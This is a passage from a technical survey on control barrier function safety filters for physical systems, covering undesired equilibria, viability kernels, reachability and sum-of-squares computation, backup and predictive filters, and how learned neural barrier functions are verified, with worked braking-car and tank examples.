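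Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium. They study original controllers that would reach a target inside the safe set from every starting state. They also assume a single barrier condition that some action can satisfy with room to spare at every safe state. Under these assumptions, a new resting point can occur only on the boundary of the safe set, where

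f + guₚ = −c g gᵀ∇h for some c > 0.

The motion under the original controller points out of the safe set, directly opposite to the filter's correction. Programs that also contain a Lyapunov condition can create resting points inside the safe set as well.

Some resting points are saddles, which the system leaves after almost any small disturbance. Others are stable and trap the system if it starts nearby. Mestres and colleagues consider a system with two state variables and a single bounded obstacle, where every undesired resting point is either a saddle or stable. They prove that the number of these points is odd and that saddles outnumber stable points by one, so there is always at least one saddle.

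Adjusting α or choosing another h for the same safe set does not move these points. A designer can instead change the original controller, the shape of the safe set or the weights that define the nearest action. These changes may not be enough, because Mestres and colleagues give an example with a nonconvex obstacle where every stabilising controller leaves a stable resting point.

The filtered system can also circle forever in a limit cycle. With two state variables, a linear α with a steep enough slope prevents this if the unsafe region consists of finitely many pieces. With three state variables, a steep slope may not be enough. In one example, the system would spiral in to its target without the filter, but a ball-shaped obstacle lies in the way. The filtered system can travel endlessly around a circle on the ball's surface, whatever h and α the designer chooses.

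A learned policy rarely comes with a proof that it reaches its target from every starting state. It may therefore stall or circle even without the filter, which can also cause this behaviour.

### States that the filter leaves unstable

A barrier condition restricts h but may leave other state variables free to grow without limit. An example is the system ẋ₁ = u and ẋ₂ = x₂ + x₁, with x₁ ≥ 0 as the safe set and h = x₁. Without control, x₂ grows. The controller u = −3x₁ − 4x₂ brings both variables to zero, but to reduce a positive x₂ it has to make x₁ negative for a while. The filter prevents this. If x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 0.1, h never falls below zero, but x₂ exceeds 2,000 after ten time units.

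Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, analyse this failure for systems with one barrier condition and unlimited inputs. They use "internal state" for the variables that h and its derivatives do not determine, here x₂. In older control theory, a system is called minimum phase if its internal state is stable when the controller holds the output at zero. A safety filter only has to keep h nonnegative, so Choi and colleagues ask whether some nonnegative input can stabilise the internal state.

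In the example it cannot, because x₁'s contribution to ẋ₂ is never negative and so cannot bring a positive x₂ back down. If the equation were ẋ₂ = −x₂ + x₁, the internal state x₂ would settle by itself whenever x₁ was small, and the condition would hold.

The new condition is weaker than the old one, since a stable internal state needs no push. It is not enough on its own to keep the whole state bounded, so the theorems add requirements such as a large enough minimum decay rate for h, which corresponds to a large α in the simplest case. Choi and colleagues recommend checking the condition for the chosen h before installing the filter. They also recommend stabilising the internal state together with the barrier condition, because the safe action nearest to the policy's proposal may not stabilise it even when another safe action would. If the condition fails, as in the example, the designer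 needs a safe set that also limits x₂.

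## Computing a safe set that the actuators can hold

A filter can protect only a set that the actuators can hold. In the tank with the fast pump, this was the whole constraint set, because the pump could match the outflow at any level. Most machines have inertia, so some states that break no limit still lead to a breach whatever the controller does next. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

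The *viability kernel* is the largest set of states from which a controller can keep the system within its constraints. A short formula describes it for a braking car. For most other systems, the designer has to compute an approximation, and the learned policy cannot enter any part of the kernel that the approximation misses.

### The stopping-distance barrier

Let D be the distance to a fixed obstacle in metres, v the speed and u the braking deceleration, which cannot exceed a. Then Ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u, and the written limit is D ≥ 0. At 20 metres a second with a = 5 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres it still satisfies D ≥ 0, but no controller can keep it from hitting the obstacle. The designer can instead use

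h = D − v²/(2a),

which is the distance that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. Its rate of change is ḣ = −v + (v/a)u. Full braking makes this zero, so every state with h ≥ 0 has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. For a moving car, the condition ḣ ≥ −αh becomes

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

At 20 metres a second and 60 metres from the obstacle, h is 20. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter requires at least 2.5 m/s² of braking. At the same speed and 40 metres away, it requires the full 5 m/s².

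Hobbs and colleagues derive the same kind of set for a spacecraft with limited thrust and identify it as the viability kernel, so a better controller could not enlarge it.

The input limit is part of h, so a change in the available braking changes the safe set. If a wet road reduces the maximum deceleration to 3 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 67 metres to stop. A filter built for 5 m/s² might not apply full braking until the car is 40 metres from the obstacle, and the car would then hit it at 12.6 m/s.

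### Relative degree and high-order barriers

If the designer skips this calculation and sets h = D, then ḣ = −v, which does not contain u, so the barrier condition puts no requirement on the brakes. The input first appears in the second derivative, D̈ = u. The *relative degree* of h is the number of differentiations needed for u to appear, which is two here and was one for the tank's level.

A *high-order control barrier function* applies the barrier condition in stages. It starts with ψ₀ = h and defines each new function as ψₖ₊₁ = ψ̇ₖ + αₖ₊₁ψₖ, until the input appears. For the car, the first stage is ψ₁ = −v + α₁D. The second requires ψ̇₁ + α₂ψ₁ ≥ 0, which gives

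u ≥ (α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂D.

This keeps ψ₁ nonnegative, so the distance obeys Ḋ ≥ −α₁D and cannot fall below zero. The guarantee therefore covers only states with D ≥ v/α₁. At the edge of that set, the required braking is α₁v.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance at 5 m/s² (m) | Distance required, α₁ = 0.25 (m) | Braking at the edge (m/s²) | Distance required, α₁ = 0.5 (m) | Braking at the edge (m/s²) |
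|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 1.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 2.5 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 40 | 80 | 5 | 40 | 10 |

At 20 metres a second, α₁ = 0.25 requires a distance of at least 80 metres and, at that distance, the car's maximum braking of 5 m/s². With α₁ = 0.5 the car may come as close as 40 metres, but the condition then requires 10 m/s², which exceeds that maximum. The quadratic program then has no solution, even though braking at 5 m/s² would still just stop the car in time. Raising α₂ does not help, because it multiplies ψ₁, which is zero at the edge of the set.

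The starting state satisfies the constraint only if α₁ ≥ v/D, and the brakes can enforce it only if α₁ ≤ a/v. Both conditions can hold only if D ≥ v²/a, which is twice the stopping distance. Replacing α₁D with the curve √(2aD) removes the extra distance and gives exactly the stopping-distance set, although the curve's slope is infinite at D = 0.

In their 2019 survey, Ames and colleagues choose the constants by pole placement, a standard technique for linear controllers. Their rule accounts for the starting state but not the input limits. High-order barriers are popular because they need only a few derivatives and no computed set, but the designer still has to check that the actuators can meet the final condition.

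### Checking that an action always exists

The check becomes harder with several limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for linear systems ẋ = Ax + Bu whose limits are linear in the state. Each barrier condition then takes the form ℓ·u + β(x) ≥ 0, where the direction ℓ is constant and β(x) is a linear function of x plus a constant.

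Conditions that share a direction set lower and upper bounds on a single number, such as a braking force. If the directions are independent and the actuator limits also reduce to separate bounds along them, an allowed action exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds an upper bound in the same direction. These comparisons define the region where the filter has a solution. A linear program, which optimises a linear objective under linear constraints, can then check that the whole intended set lies in that region. It can also choose the final gains, such as the car's α₂.

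Mousavi and colleagues apply the test to an object with a position and a velocity, subject to five limits, whose input must stay between −2 and 2. With the original gains, one condition requires an input of at least 2.6 at position 2 and velocity −2.8, which is more than the maximum of 2. They then halve the first-stage gain of two limits, which shrinks the set. The test shows that the filter is solvable throughout this smaller set for any common final gain of 7/19 or more. The test also detects conflicts that no final gain can remove, as with the car at α₁ = 0.5.

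Their larger example is an aircraft whose design model has eight state variables, two inputs and six conditions that act along only two directions. In a nonlinear flight simulation, the filter kept the sideways load at 0.00771 g, under a limit of 0.008 g. A filter without this limit let it reach 0.00975 g. The certificates apply to the linear model in continuous time, so the flight simulation provides only empirical support for the nonlinear aircraft.

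### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the viability kernel itself. The designer supplies the dynamics, the input limits, a bound on the disturbance and a function l(x) that is nonnegative exactly on the constraint set. For the car, l can be D. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines the value V of a state as the lowest l that the system reaches within a time horizon when the controller maximizes that minimum and the disturbance minimizes it. If V is negative, the worst disturbance causes a breach whatever the controller does.

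The computer places a grid over the state space, sets V = l at the end of the horizon and works backwards in time, solving

0 = min{ l − V, ∂V/∂t + maxᵤ min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d) }

at every grid point. The first term prevents V from exceeding the present margin, and the second carries the effect of later dangers back to earlier states. As the horizon grows, the states with V ≥ 0 shrink towards the viability kernel. For the car, V approaches D − v²/(2a). If a downhill slope could cancel up to 2 of the 5 m/s², the same calculation would give the 67-metre requirement.

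The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, five need 10 billion and ten need 10²⁰. A five-variable example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* needs about 159 million points, even with only 13 along one axis. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes. Switching between modes, such as gears, adds more computation. In the algorithm of *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), computation grows with the square of the number of modes. A finite grid also gives only an approximate V, so the designer needs a margin at the edge of the set.

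Even an exact V is awkward to use in a filter. The optimal controller never lets V fall, and a filter that enforces this restricts the policy even deep inside the safe set. The usual remedy, switching to the safe action only near the edge, makes the control jerky. Choi and colleagues multiply the margin at each future time by e^(γs), where s is the time from now. The resulting function has the same safe set as V but may fall at a rate of up to γ times its own value, like h in the barrier condition. A quadratic program can then find the action wherever the function is differentiable.

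The grid method needs much less computation for monotone systems, in which a higher starting state leads to higher states later under the same inputs. If the limits are also only upper limits, every state below a safe state is safe. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*, therefore store one threshold per column of the grid and find it by binary search. A cube with 1,000 cells on each side has a billion cells but only a million columns. They computed sets on three-dimensional grids of a billion cells in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the set when conditions change. The method works only for monotone systems, and the braking car is not monotone in these variables because more speed now means less distance later.

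### Sums of squares and matrix inequalities

If polynomials describe the system, a computer can search for a polynomial h without a grid. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares can never be negative, and a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices, can test whether such a sum exists. The designer supplies the dynamics, a polynomial ρ that is nonnegative in the constraint set, and a controller β that respects the input limits. Ames and colleagues look for an h and two sum-of-squares polynomials s₁ and s₂ such that both of these expressions are sums of squares:

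−h − ε + s₁ρ  and  ḣ + αh − s₂h.

Here ε is a small positive number and ḣ is the rate of change of h under β. The first expression makes h negative wherever ρ is negative, so the safe set lies inside the constraint set. The second gives ḣ ≥ −αh wherever h is nonnegative, so β satisfies the barrier condition.

We can check the car's certificate by hand. We use ρ = D, full braking at 5 m/s² as β, and h = D − v²/10 − ε. With s₁ = 1, the first expression is v²/10, which is a square. Full braking makes ḣ zero, so with s₂ = α, the second expression is zero.

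In general, h and s₂ are both unknown and multiplied together, so a single semidefinite program cannot find both. The usual remedy is to alternate between them, fixing one and solving for the other. This needs a workable first guess and can stop at a set smaller than the best one. A failed search does not show that no safe set exists, because a higher-degree polynomial might have worked.

As variables are added, the problem grows more slowly than a grid would, but still quickly. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables, 210 in six and 10,626 in twenty. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) describes a search for one barrier function and one compatible Lyapunov function for a satellite with control limits. That search had 9,404 decision variables and 1,756 constraints. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using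 Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

For a linear system, the designer can restrict the search to ellipsoids, defined by h = 1 − xᵀPx, and linear controllers u = Kx that keep the state inside them. The conditions then become matrix inequalities, and one semidefinite program can find P and K. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this method for groups of linear systems because this method scales better than general sum-of-squares synthesis.

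An ellipsoid fits box-shaped limits poorly. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an object must keep its position and velocity between −1 and 1, using an acceleration in the same range. Their ellipse covers about 75 percent of the area of the viability kernel.

### Polytopes for linear models

A polytope, a region with flat sides, fits such limits more closely. The standard calculation for a linear model in discrete time starts with the constraint set and removes every state from which no permitted action keeps the system in the set at the next step. It repeats this with the remaining states until there are none left to remove.

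For the car with one-second steps and 5 m/s² of braking, the distance required at 20 metres a second grows as follows:

1. After one pass it is 17.5 metres, enough to avoid a collision during the next second.
2. After two passes it is 30 metres.
3. After three passes it is 37.5 metres.
4. After four passes it is 40 metres, and further passes do not change it.

*On Sampling Time and Invariance* (2025) describes each pass as a projection. The computer forms the polytope of all state-action pairs that lead back into the set, then keeps the states that have at least one such action. To allow for disturbances, it keeps only states with an action that works for every disturbance within the bound. The result is a safe set defined by the inequalities Hx ≤ 1, which a filter can use directly. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) measures the margin by how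 far the safe set could shrink towards the origin and still contain the state.

Each pass can add faces, and projection takes much more computation as variables and faces multiply. According to *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025), the recursion usually does not finish in finite time and suits only low-dimensional systems. Stopping early is dangerous because the unfinished set is too large. After two passes, the car's set would still include a distance of 30 metres at 20 metres a second, which is too short for the car to stop.

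Designers can fix the number or arrangement of a polytope's faces in advance, but *On Universal Minkowski Classes of Polytopes* (2026) explains that finding a robust controlled-invariant set is then typically a nonconvex problem, even for a linear system. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* instead uses zonotopes, symmetric polytopes that a computer can store as a centre and a list of directions. Zonotopes can be used for much larger systems, but their shapes are more restricted.

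### Backup controllers

With a backup controller, the designer doesn't have to compute the whole safe set in advance. The designer needs only to supply a manoeuvre, such as full braking, and a small *backup set* already known to be safe, such as standing still. At each control step, the computer simulates the manoeuvre from the current state for a time T. If the simulated path respects the limits and ends in the backup set, the state is safe. Hobbs and colleagues list other backup sets, including loiter circles for aircraft and closed orbits for spacecraft.

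Ames and colleagues define h as the smallest margin along the simulated path over an infinite time horizon. Under smoothness conditions, this h is a control barrier function and the backup action always satisfies its barrier condition, so the filter always has a solution within the input limits. For the car under full braking, h is again D − v²/(2a).

A finite T makes the set smaller. If T is 3 seconds, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s is still moving at 5 m/s when the simulation ends, so its state fails the test even on an empty road. The car needs 4 seconds to stop. A weak backup manoeuvre also shrinks the set, since a backup that brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop the car, even if the brakes can deliver 5 m/s². A longer simulation admits more states, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its prediction becomes more sensitive to noise.

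In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train the backup manoeuvre by reinforcement learning. They first certify a small set around an equilibrium and a linear controller that keeps the system inside it. A neural network then learns to bring the system into that set quickly without breaking a limit. The reward is βᴺ (with β < 1) if the system arrives safely after N steps, and zero otherwise. Nobody has to prove that the network works everywhere, because the filter simulates it from each state and counts as safe only the states from which it succeeds.

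The first test system was a simulated vehicle with three state variables. The learned manoeuvre could recover from 33 percent of the test region outside the certified set, compared with 23 percent for a hand-designed one. With a longer simulation time, the learned set covered 98.18 percent of the Hamilton-Jacobi set on one cross-section. The second system was a quadrotor with ten state variables flying under a 3-metre ceiling. The share of task-relevant states from which it could recover rose from 60 to 84 percent. A grid calculation in ten dimensions is infeasible, so nobody knows how close this set is to the viability kernel.

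The computation needed to find how a simulated path depends on its starting state grows as Nn³, for n state variables and N simulated points. Doubling the variables from five to ten multiplies that computation by eight, but would make a state-space grid with 100 points per variable 10 billion times larger. On one graphics processor, the quadrotor's backup took 40 minutes to train, and each filtered decision took 0.62 milliseconds. The proof assumes exactly known dynamics and no disturbances. Neural barrier functions have been tested on higher-dimensional systems, with up to 16 dimensions, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that such learned approximations lack formal guarantees.

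### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a safe manoeuvre at each step instead of using a fixed one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, write the search as an optimisation over the next N actions:

minimise ‖uₚ − u₀‖ subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), the input and state limits at every step, and x_N in S_f.

Here uₚ is the input the policy proposes, and S_f is a terminal set in which a known controller can keep the state. The filter applies only u₀, measures the new state and solves the problem again.

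If the first problem has a solution, all later ones do too, because at each step the filter can follow the rest of the old plan and add one action that keeps the system in S_f. The states for which the problem has a solution therefore form a safe set, although nobody has computed it explicitly. This set contains every state from which a backup manoeuvre made of the same steps would reach S_f in time, and usually more, because the optimiser can choose a different manoeuvre for each state.

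The computer has to solve the whole problem before each control step, which may take too long for nonlinear systems. A small terminal set also requires a long plan. With one-second steps and standstill as the terminal set, the car at 20 metres a second needs a four-step plan (N = 4), and a three-step plan fails even on a clear road.

The problem can also have no solution when an unexpected disturbance pushes the state outside the feasible set, which leaves the filter without an action to apply. Wabersich and Zeilinger add slack to the predicted state limits and the terminal condition, and calculate the smallest slack needed before choosing the action. They also tighten the state limits slightly along the plan. The total slack then falls from one step to the next, and the system returns to the feasible set if no further disturbance acts. This recovery works from a region around the feasible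 set, and the system may break its state limits on the way back. They demonstrated the method in simulations of a nonlinear vehicle and a linear system with two state variables.

### What a small safe set costs

A safe set that is smaller than necessary is still safe, but it rules out useful actions. Suppose the car starts 80 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres a second and has to come within 1 metre of it. The stopping-distance barrier and the high-order barrier with α₁ = 0.25 both prevent a collision with the same brakes. The approach can take as little as 5.4 seconds with the stopping-distance barrier. It takes at least 17.5 seconds with the high-order barrier, which limits the speed in metres per second to a quarter of the remaining distance in metres.

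Yun and colleagues measured this loss of tracking accuracy on paths designed to leave the permitted region, so no safe controller could follow them exactly. The simulated vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre while its target path swung out to 2.5 metres. The learned backup gave a typical sideways error of 0.53 metres, compared with 0.97 for the hand-designed backup and 1.75 for a barrier function from sum-of-squares synthesis. All three kept the vehicle within the limits in all 10,000 test runs.

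For the quadrotor, the position errors were 0.59 metres with the learned backup, 1.34 with the hand-designed one and 3.71 with a high-order barrier. Relative degree partly explains the high-order barrier's error. Thrust appears in the second derivative of height, but the commands that rotate the aircraft appear only in higher derivatives, so the high-order condition restricts only thrust and cannot use rotation to avoid the ceiling. The comparison between the two backups is the best evidence of how much a small safe set increases the error, because the rest of the method was the same. The other filters also differed in how they calculated the safe action.

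## Learned barrier functions and how they are verified

A designer can also train a neural network to compute h, adjusting its weights until its output behaves like a barrier function at many sampled states. This needs neither a formula for h nor a grid over the state space, but the trained network is only a candidate until someone proves that the barrier condition also holds between the samples.

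### Why designers learn h

Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for learning a barrier function. For some applications the function is hard to write by hand, and the designer does not know in advance how large the safe set could be. Sum-of-squares searches can also need high-degree polynomials. For example, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, use a test system with only two state variables and quadratic dynamics. Earlier researchers reported that methods based on matrix inequalities find no barrier function for this system below degree six.

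A mobile robot discovers obstacles as it moves, so nobody can compute its h beforehand. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) train a network on Hamilton-Jacobi solutions to output an h for each new map of the surroundings. They write h = d − r, where d is the distance to the nearest observed obstacle and r is a learned correction. For the braking car, d is the distance D and the exact r is the stopping distance, v²/(2a).

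The network's last layer keeps r from going negative, so h never exceeds d and the safe set never overlaps an observed obstacle. That is the design's only guarantee, so if the network outputs 30 metres for a car that needs 40, the safe set will include states from which a collision is unavoidable. In simulations and hardware tests with a ground robot and a quadcopter, the method succeeded more often than the alternatives.

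### The three training losses

Training starts with states that the designer has labelled safe or unsafe. The program then minimises the average of three penalties, with ε a small margin:

- On safe states, max(0, ε − h(x)) penalises an h that is not clearly positive.
- On unsafe states, max(0, ε + h(x)) penalises an h that is not clearly negative.
- The third penalty, max(0, ε − [ḣ + αh]), applies where even the best permitted action fails the barrier condition.

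Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) use penalties of this form, with ε around 0.01, in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*. They train a second network alongside the first to supply the action in the third penalty. Their function also serves as a Lyapunov function because it has to guide the system to a target.

Poorly chosen labels can make the penalties conflict. If the designer labels a state safe because it breaks no limit, but the car can no longer stop in time, the first penalty pushes h up at that state and the third pushes it down. Dawson and colleagues leave a band of states between the two groups unlabelled, so that training can place the edge of the set within that band. Vertovec and colleagues train first on the sign of h alone, then gradually increase the weight of the barrier condition, and they put extra weight on the unsafe states where h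 is highest.

### Why a low loss is not a proof

For the car with 5 m/s² of braking, the exact barrier function is h = D − v²/10. Suppose training produces h = D − v²/10.2, which would be correct for braking of 5.1 m/s². At v = 20 m/s and D = 39.5 metres, the learned h is 0.28, so the filter classifies the state as safe, but the car needs 40 metres to stop.

With α = 0.5, the barrier condition fails only in a thin band along the edge of the set. The band covers about 0.4 percent of the states with speeds up to 20 metres a second and distances up to 100 metres. The third penalty, without its margin, averages about 0.0005 over all those states, and 100 random samples would all miss the band about two times in three.

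Dawson and colleagues found the same pattern in their own networks. Plots of two-dimensional slices showed that most states met the condition, with small violations on a sparse subset. According to a theory they cite, such violations cause only temporary overshoots, so the certificate still holds, but on a smaller set. An overshoot still violates a hard constraint unless the smaller set leaves room for it. They also concede that good simulation results do not replace rigorous verification.

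### Checking a ReLU network piece by piece

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions, and within each region h is a linear function, w·x + b. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure for an exact test. For a system ẋ = f(x), the set is forward invariant if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point in each region that the boundary crosses. This is Nagumo's condition applied to one flat piece at a time. The paper's theorem also covers the corners between pieces, where h has no gradient.

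The program first finds one state with positive h and one with negative h, then repeatedly halves the line between them to locate a piece of the boundary. It then moves to neighbouring regions until it has found every piece of that connected boundary. In each region, an optimiser searches for a point where w·f(x) is negative, since one such point disproves the barrier. If the optimiser finds none and the dynamics are nonlinear, a solver has to prove that none exists.

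Ren and colleagues tested 24 networks, proved 17 valid and disproved the other seven. The table gives some of their results.

| State variables | Neurons in each hidden layer | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64, 64 | 3.6 minutes | proved |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours | proved |
| 4 | 48 | 2.8 hours | proved |
| 4 | 24, 24 | 6.3 hours | disproved |
| 6 | 8, 8 | 5.8 minutes | proved |
| 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours | proved |
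| 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours | disproved |

With six state variables, increasing the number of neurons from 16 to 24 multiplied the time by 89. The systems also had no free control input, so the test certifies only a controller that is already fixed. For a filter, it would also have to show that at every state in the set, some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition.

### Solvers and branch-and-bound

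A satisfiability solver can check a barrier function h with the control input included by searching for a state where h is nonnegative but every permitted action breaks the barrier condition. The barrier is valid if the solver proves that no such state exists and that h is negative at every unsafe state. The solver dReal handles sines and exponentials as well as polynomials, but only to a chosen numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may not be real, though its proofs of validity are sound.

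Branch-and-bound divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates bounds for each. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes the version for ReLU networks, which the tools αβ-CROWN and Marabou use. The program picks a neuron and treats its two linear cases separately, so it no longer has to approximate that neuron. Twenty-four neurons could produce 16.8 million combinations, but the program drops a case as soon as the bounds are tight enough to decide it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on applying αβ-CROWN to control.

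Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions), a method that also works for smooth neurons. They calculate linear bounds on h, its gradient and the dynamics in each simplex. If the condition holds in the worst case within these bounds, the simplex passes. If it fails even in the best case, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and checks each part. Input limits add little work because ḣ is linear in the action, so each actuator's best setting is at one of its limits.

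On two benchmarks using networks with 128 hidden neurons, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. A network with 512 hidden neurons took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The slowest check took 36 minutes and examined three million simplices. The benchmarks were small systems, such as a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables. The computer had an ordinary desktop graphics card.

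These bounds can prove the barrier condition only where it holds with some margin. With the car's exact h, full braking at the edge of the set only just satisfies the condition, so any approximate bound is inconclusive there and the splitting never ends. A designer who wants a proof from this method therefore has to accept a slightly smaller set. The check also covers only a bounded box of states, so if h is positive at the edge of the box, the system could leave there and the certificate would no longer apply.

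### Retraining on counterexamples

A failed check usually produces a state that violates the condition, and the designer can add that state to the training data. For the car, the verifier might return 39.5 metres at 20 metres a second. The training program then adjusts h near that state, and the verifier searches again. If the verifier finds no more violations, the loop ends with a proof. But correcting h in one place can create a violation in another, and the loop is not guaranteed to end.

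The software packages FOSSIL and SynNBC work this way. According to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), FOSSIL often needs many cycles, each with up to 1,000 passes through the training data. The paper's method calculates the loss over whole sets of states instead of single points, so a network is valid as soon as training converges. On most benchmarks, training converged in only a few passes, but the pass counts are not directly comparable because a pass over sets takes more computation than a pass over points. Training is also not guaranteed to converge, and systems with polynomial or more complicated dynamics needed deeper networks.

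### What statistical guarantees cover

When a network is too large to verify, the designer can test it on random states and calculate an upper limit on the share that violate the barrier condition. If 10,000 independent states all pass, Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of an average, gives 95 percent confidence that at most 1.2 percent of states violate the condition. The sharper calculation, also used for the simulated days without a breach, lowers that limit to 0.03 percent. Both calculations require samples that were not used in training.

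This bounds the share of bad states, which may differ greatly from the share of time the system spends in them. A policy that repeatedly drives the system toward a limit keeps it near the edge of the safe set, where the car's bad states are.

Conformal prediction applies to whole runs instead. The designer simulates 999 runs with random starting states and disturbances, and records how far each one strays beyond the limit. If the next run comes from the same distribution, the chance that it strays further than all 999 is at most one in 1,000. That probability is an average over possible sets of 999 runs, so the risk can be higher for an unlucky set. Adding the worst recorded excursion to the filter as a safety margin changes how the system behaves, so the calculation then needs new runs.

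Samples can support a full proof if the designer knows how fast the tested quantity can change between them. If it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and every sample passes by at least 0.01, the proof needs a sample within 0.01 of every state. To cover a cube with sides of length 1, a regular grid needs 100 million samples in four dimensions and about 3.4 trillion in six.

### Barriers without a model

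A filter that uses a learned h still needs a model at run time to calculate ḣ or the next state. A *state-action control barrier function* takes both the state and the action as inputs, so the filter can check whether an action is safe by evaluating the function. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for systems with a known model, to make the filter's optimisation faster. The paper's function is quadratic in the action, which keeps the search for the nearest safe action convex even when the dynamics are nonlinear.

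Let H(x, u) be such a function, with positive values for safe actions. Every state in the safe set must have a permitted action with H ≥ 0, and every such action must lead to another state in the set. For the tank with one-minute steps, H can be the margin after the next step:

H(L, q) = 5 − L − (q − 0.5)/10.

When the level is 4.9 metres, this allows an inflow of up to 1.5 cubic metres a minute. A network could learn H from records of level, inflow and next level, without anyone measuring the floor area. But if the learned H is 2 centimetres too high, the filter will allow 1.7 cubic metres a minute, and the level will reach 5.02 metres.

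He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, study how to allow for such errors. One of their methods learns from an expert controller that is known to be safe from some starting states, such as an emergency braking rule. Let ε now be the largest error in the learned conditions. If the filter insisted on H ≥ 0, an error could make it reject every action, so it accepts any action with

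H ≥ −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β).

To compensate, the designer tightens the state limits by 2ε/(1 − β), where β, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its margin that the system must keep at each step under the expert. If ε bounds the error at every state in the set and for every action, the system stays within the original limits for all time.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle with four state variables among four obstacles. With ε = 0.083 and β = 0.1, the theorem requires a tightening of 0.18, and they used 0.2. This reduced the permitted speed range from 0–1 to 0.2–0.8. With β = 0.9 and the same error, the tightening would be 1.66, and no permitted speeds would remain.

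The theorem is sound, but the experiment did not establish its main condition. He and colleagues checked the error at the training samples and used Hoeffding's inequality to extend the result to all states "with high confidence". The inequality limits only the share of states with a larger error, and in its usual form it does not apply to samples the network was trained on. The solvers described above cannot check the remaining states, because they need the dynamics. Two systems can agree on every recorded transition and still differ elsewhere, so no finite set of records can establish ε without a further assumption, such as a limit on how sharply the dynamics change. He and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a useful limit of this kind for an unknown system.

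The paper's other method without an expert uses reinforcement learning. It found a larger safe set, but the paper gives no guarantee for it because its error may be unbounded. The hard guarantee therefore requires a bound on the error everywhere, which data alone have not provided.

Collecting the data is also a problem. A plant's records contain few states near the limits, because operators avoid them, yet H has to be most accurate there. He and colleagues acknowledge that gathering the samples will inevitably break the safety limits. They suggest using a simulator instead, but the filter then depends on how well the simulator matches the plant.

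## Errors in the model, the measurements and the timing

The barrier theorem assumes an exact model, exact measurements and continuous updates, which no real plant has. How far the system strays outside the safe set depends on the type of error as well as its size, and a value of α that reduces one kind of overshoot can cause another.

### A wrong outflow

Suppose the formula in the tank's filter contains an outflow of 0.5 cubic metres a minute, but a partly closed valve has reduced the real outflow to 0.3. The policy keeps proposing full flow, so the pump delivers the filter's cap, q = 0.5 + 10αh. The margin changes at the rate

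ḣ = (0.3 − q)/10 = −αh − 0.02,

which reaches zero when h = −0.02/α. The level therefore settles at 5.2 metres with α = 0.1 and at 5.04 metres with α = 0.5. It stays above the limit for as long as the error lasts, but it stops rising because the cap falls as h becomes more negative.

Under this weaker guarantee, called *input-to-state safety*, a bounded disturbance causes at most a bounded excursion beyond the safe set. With a linear α, an error that lowers ḣ by at most e cannot push h below −e/α. Xu and colleagues proved an early result of this kind in 2015. Under a small enough disturbance, the system converges to a slightly larger set, and if the disturbance falls to zero as the state returns to the boundary, the original set remains invariant. The result requires the barrier condition to hold outside the safe set as well.

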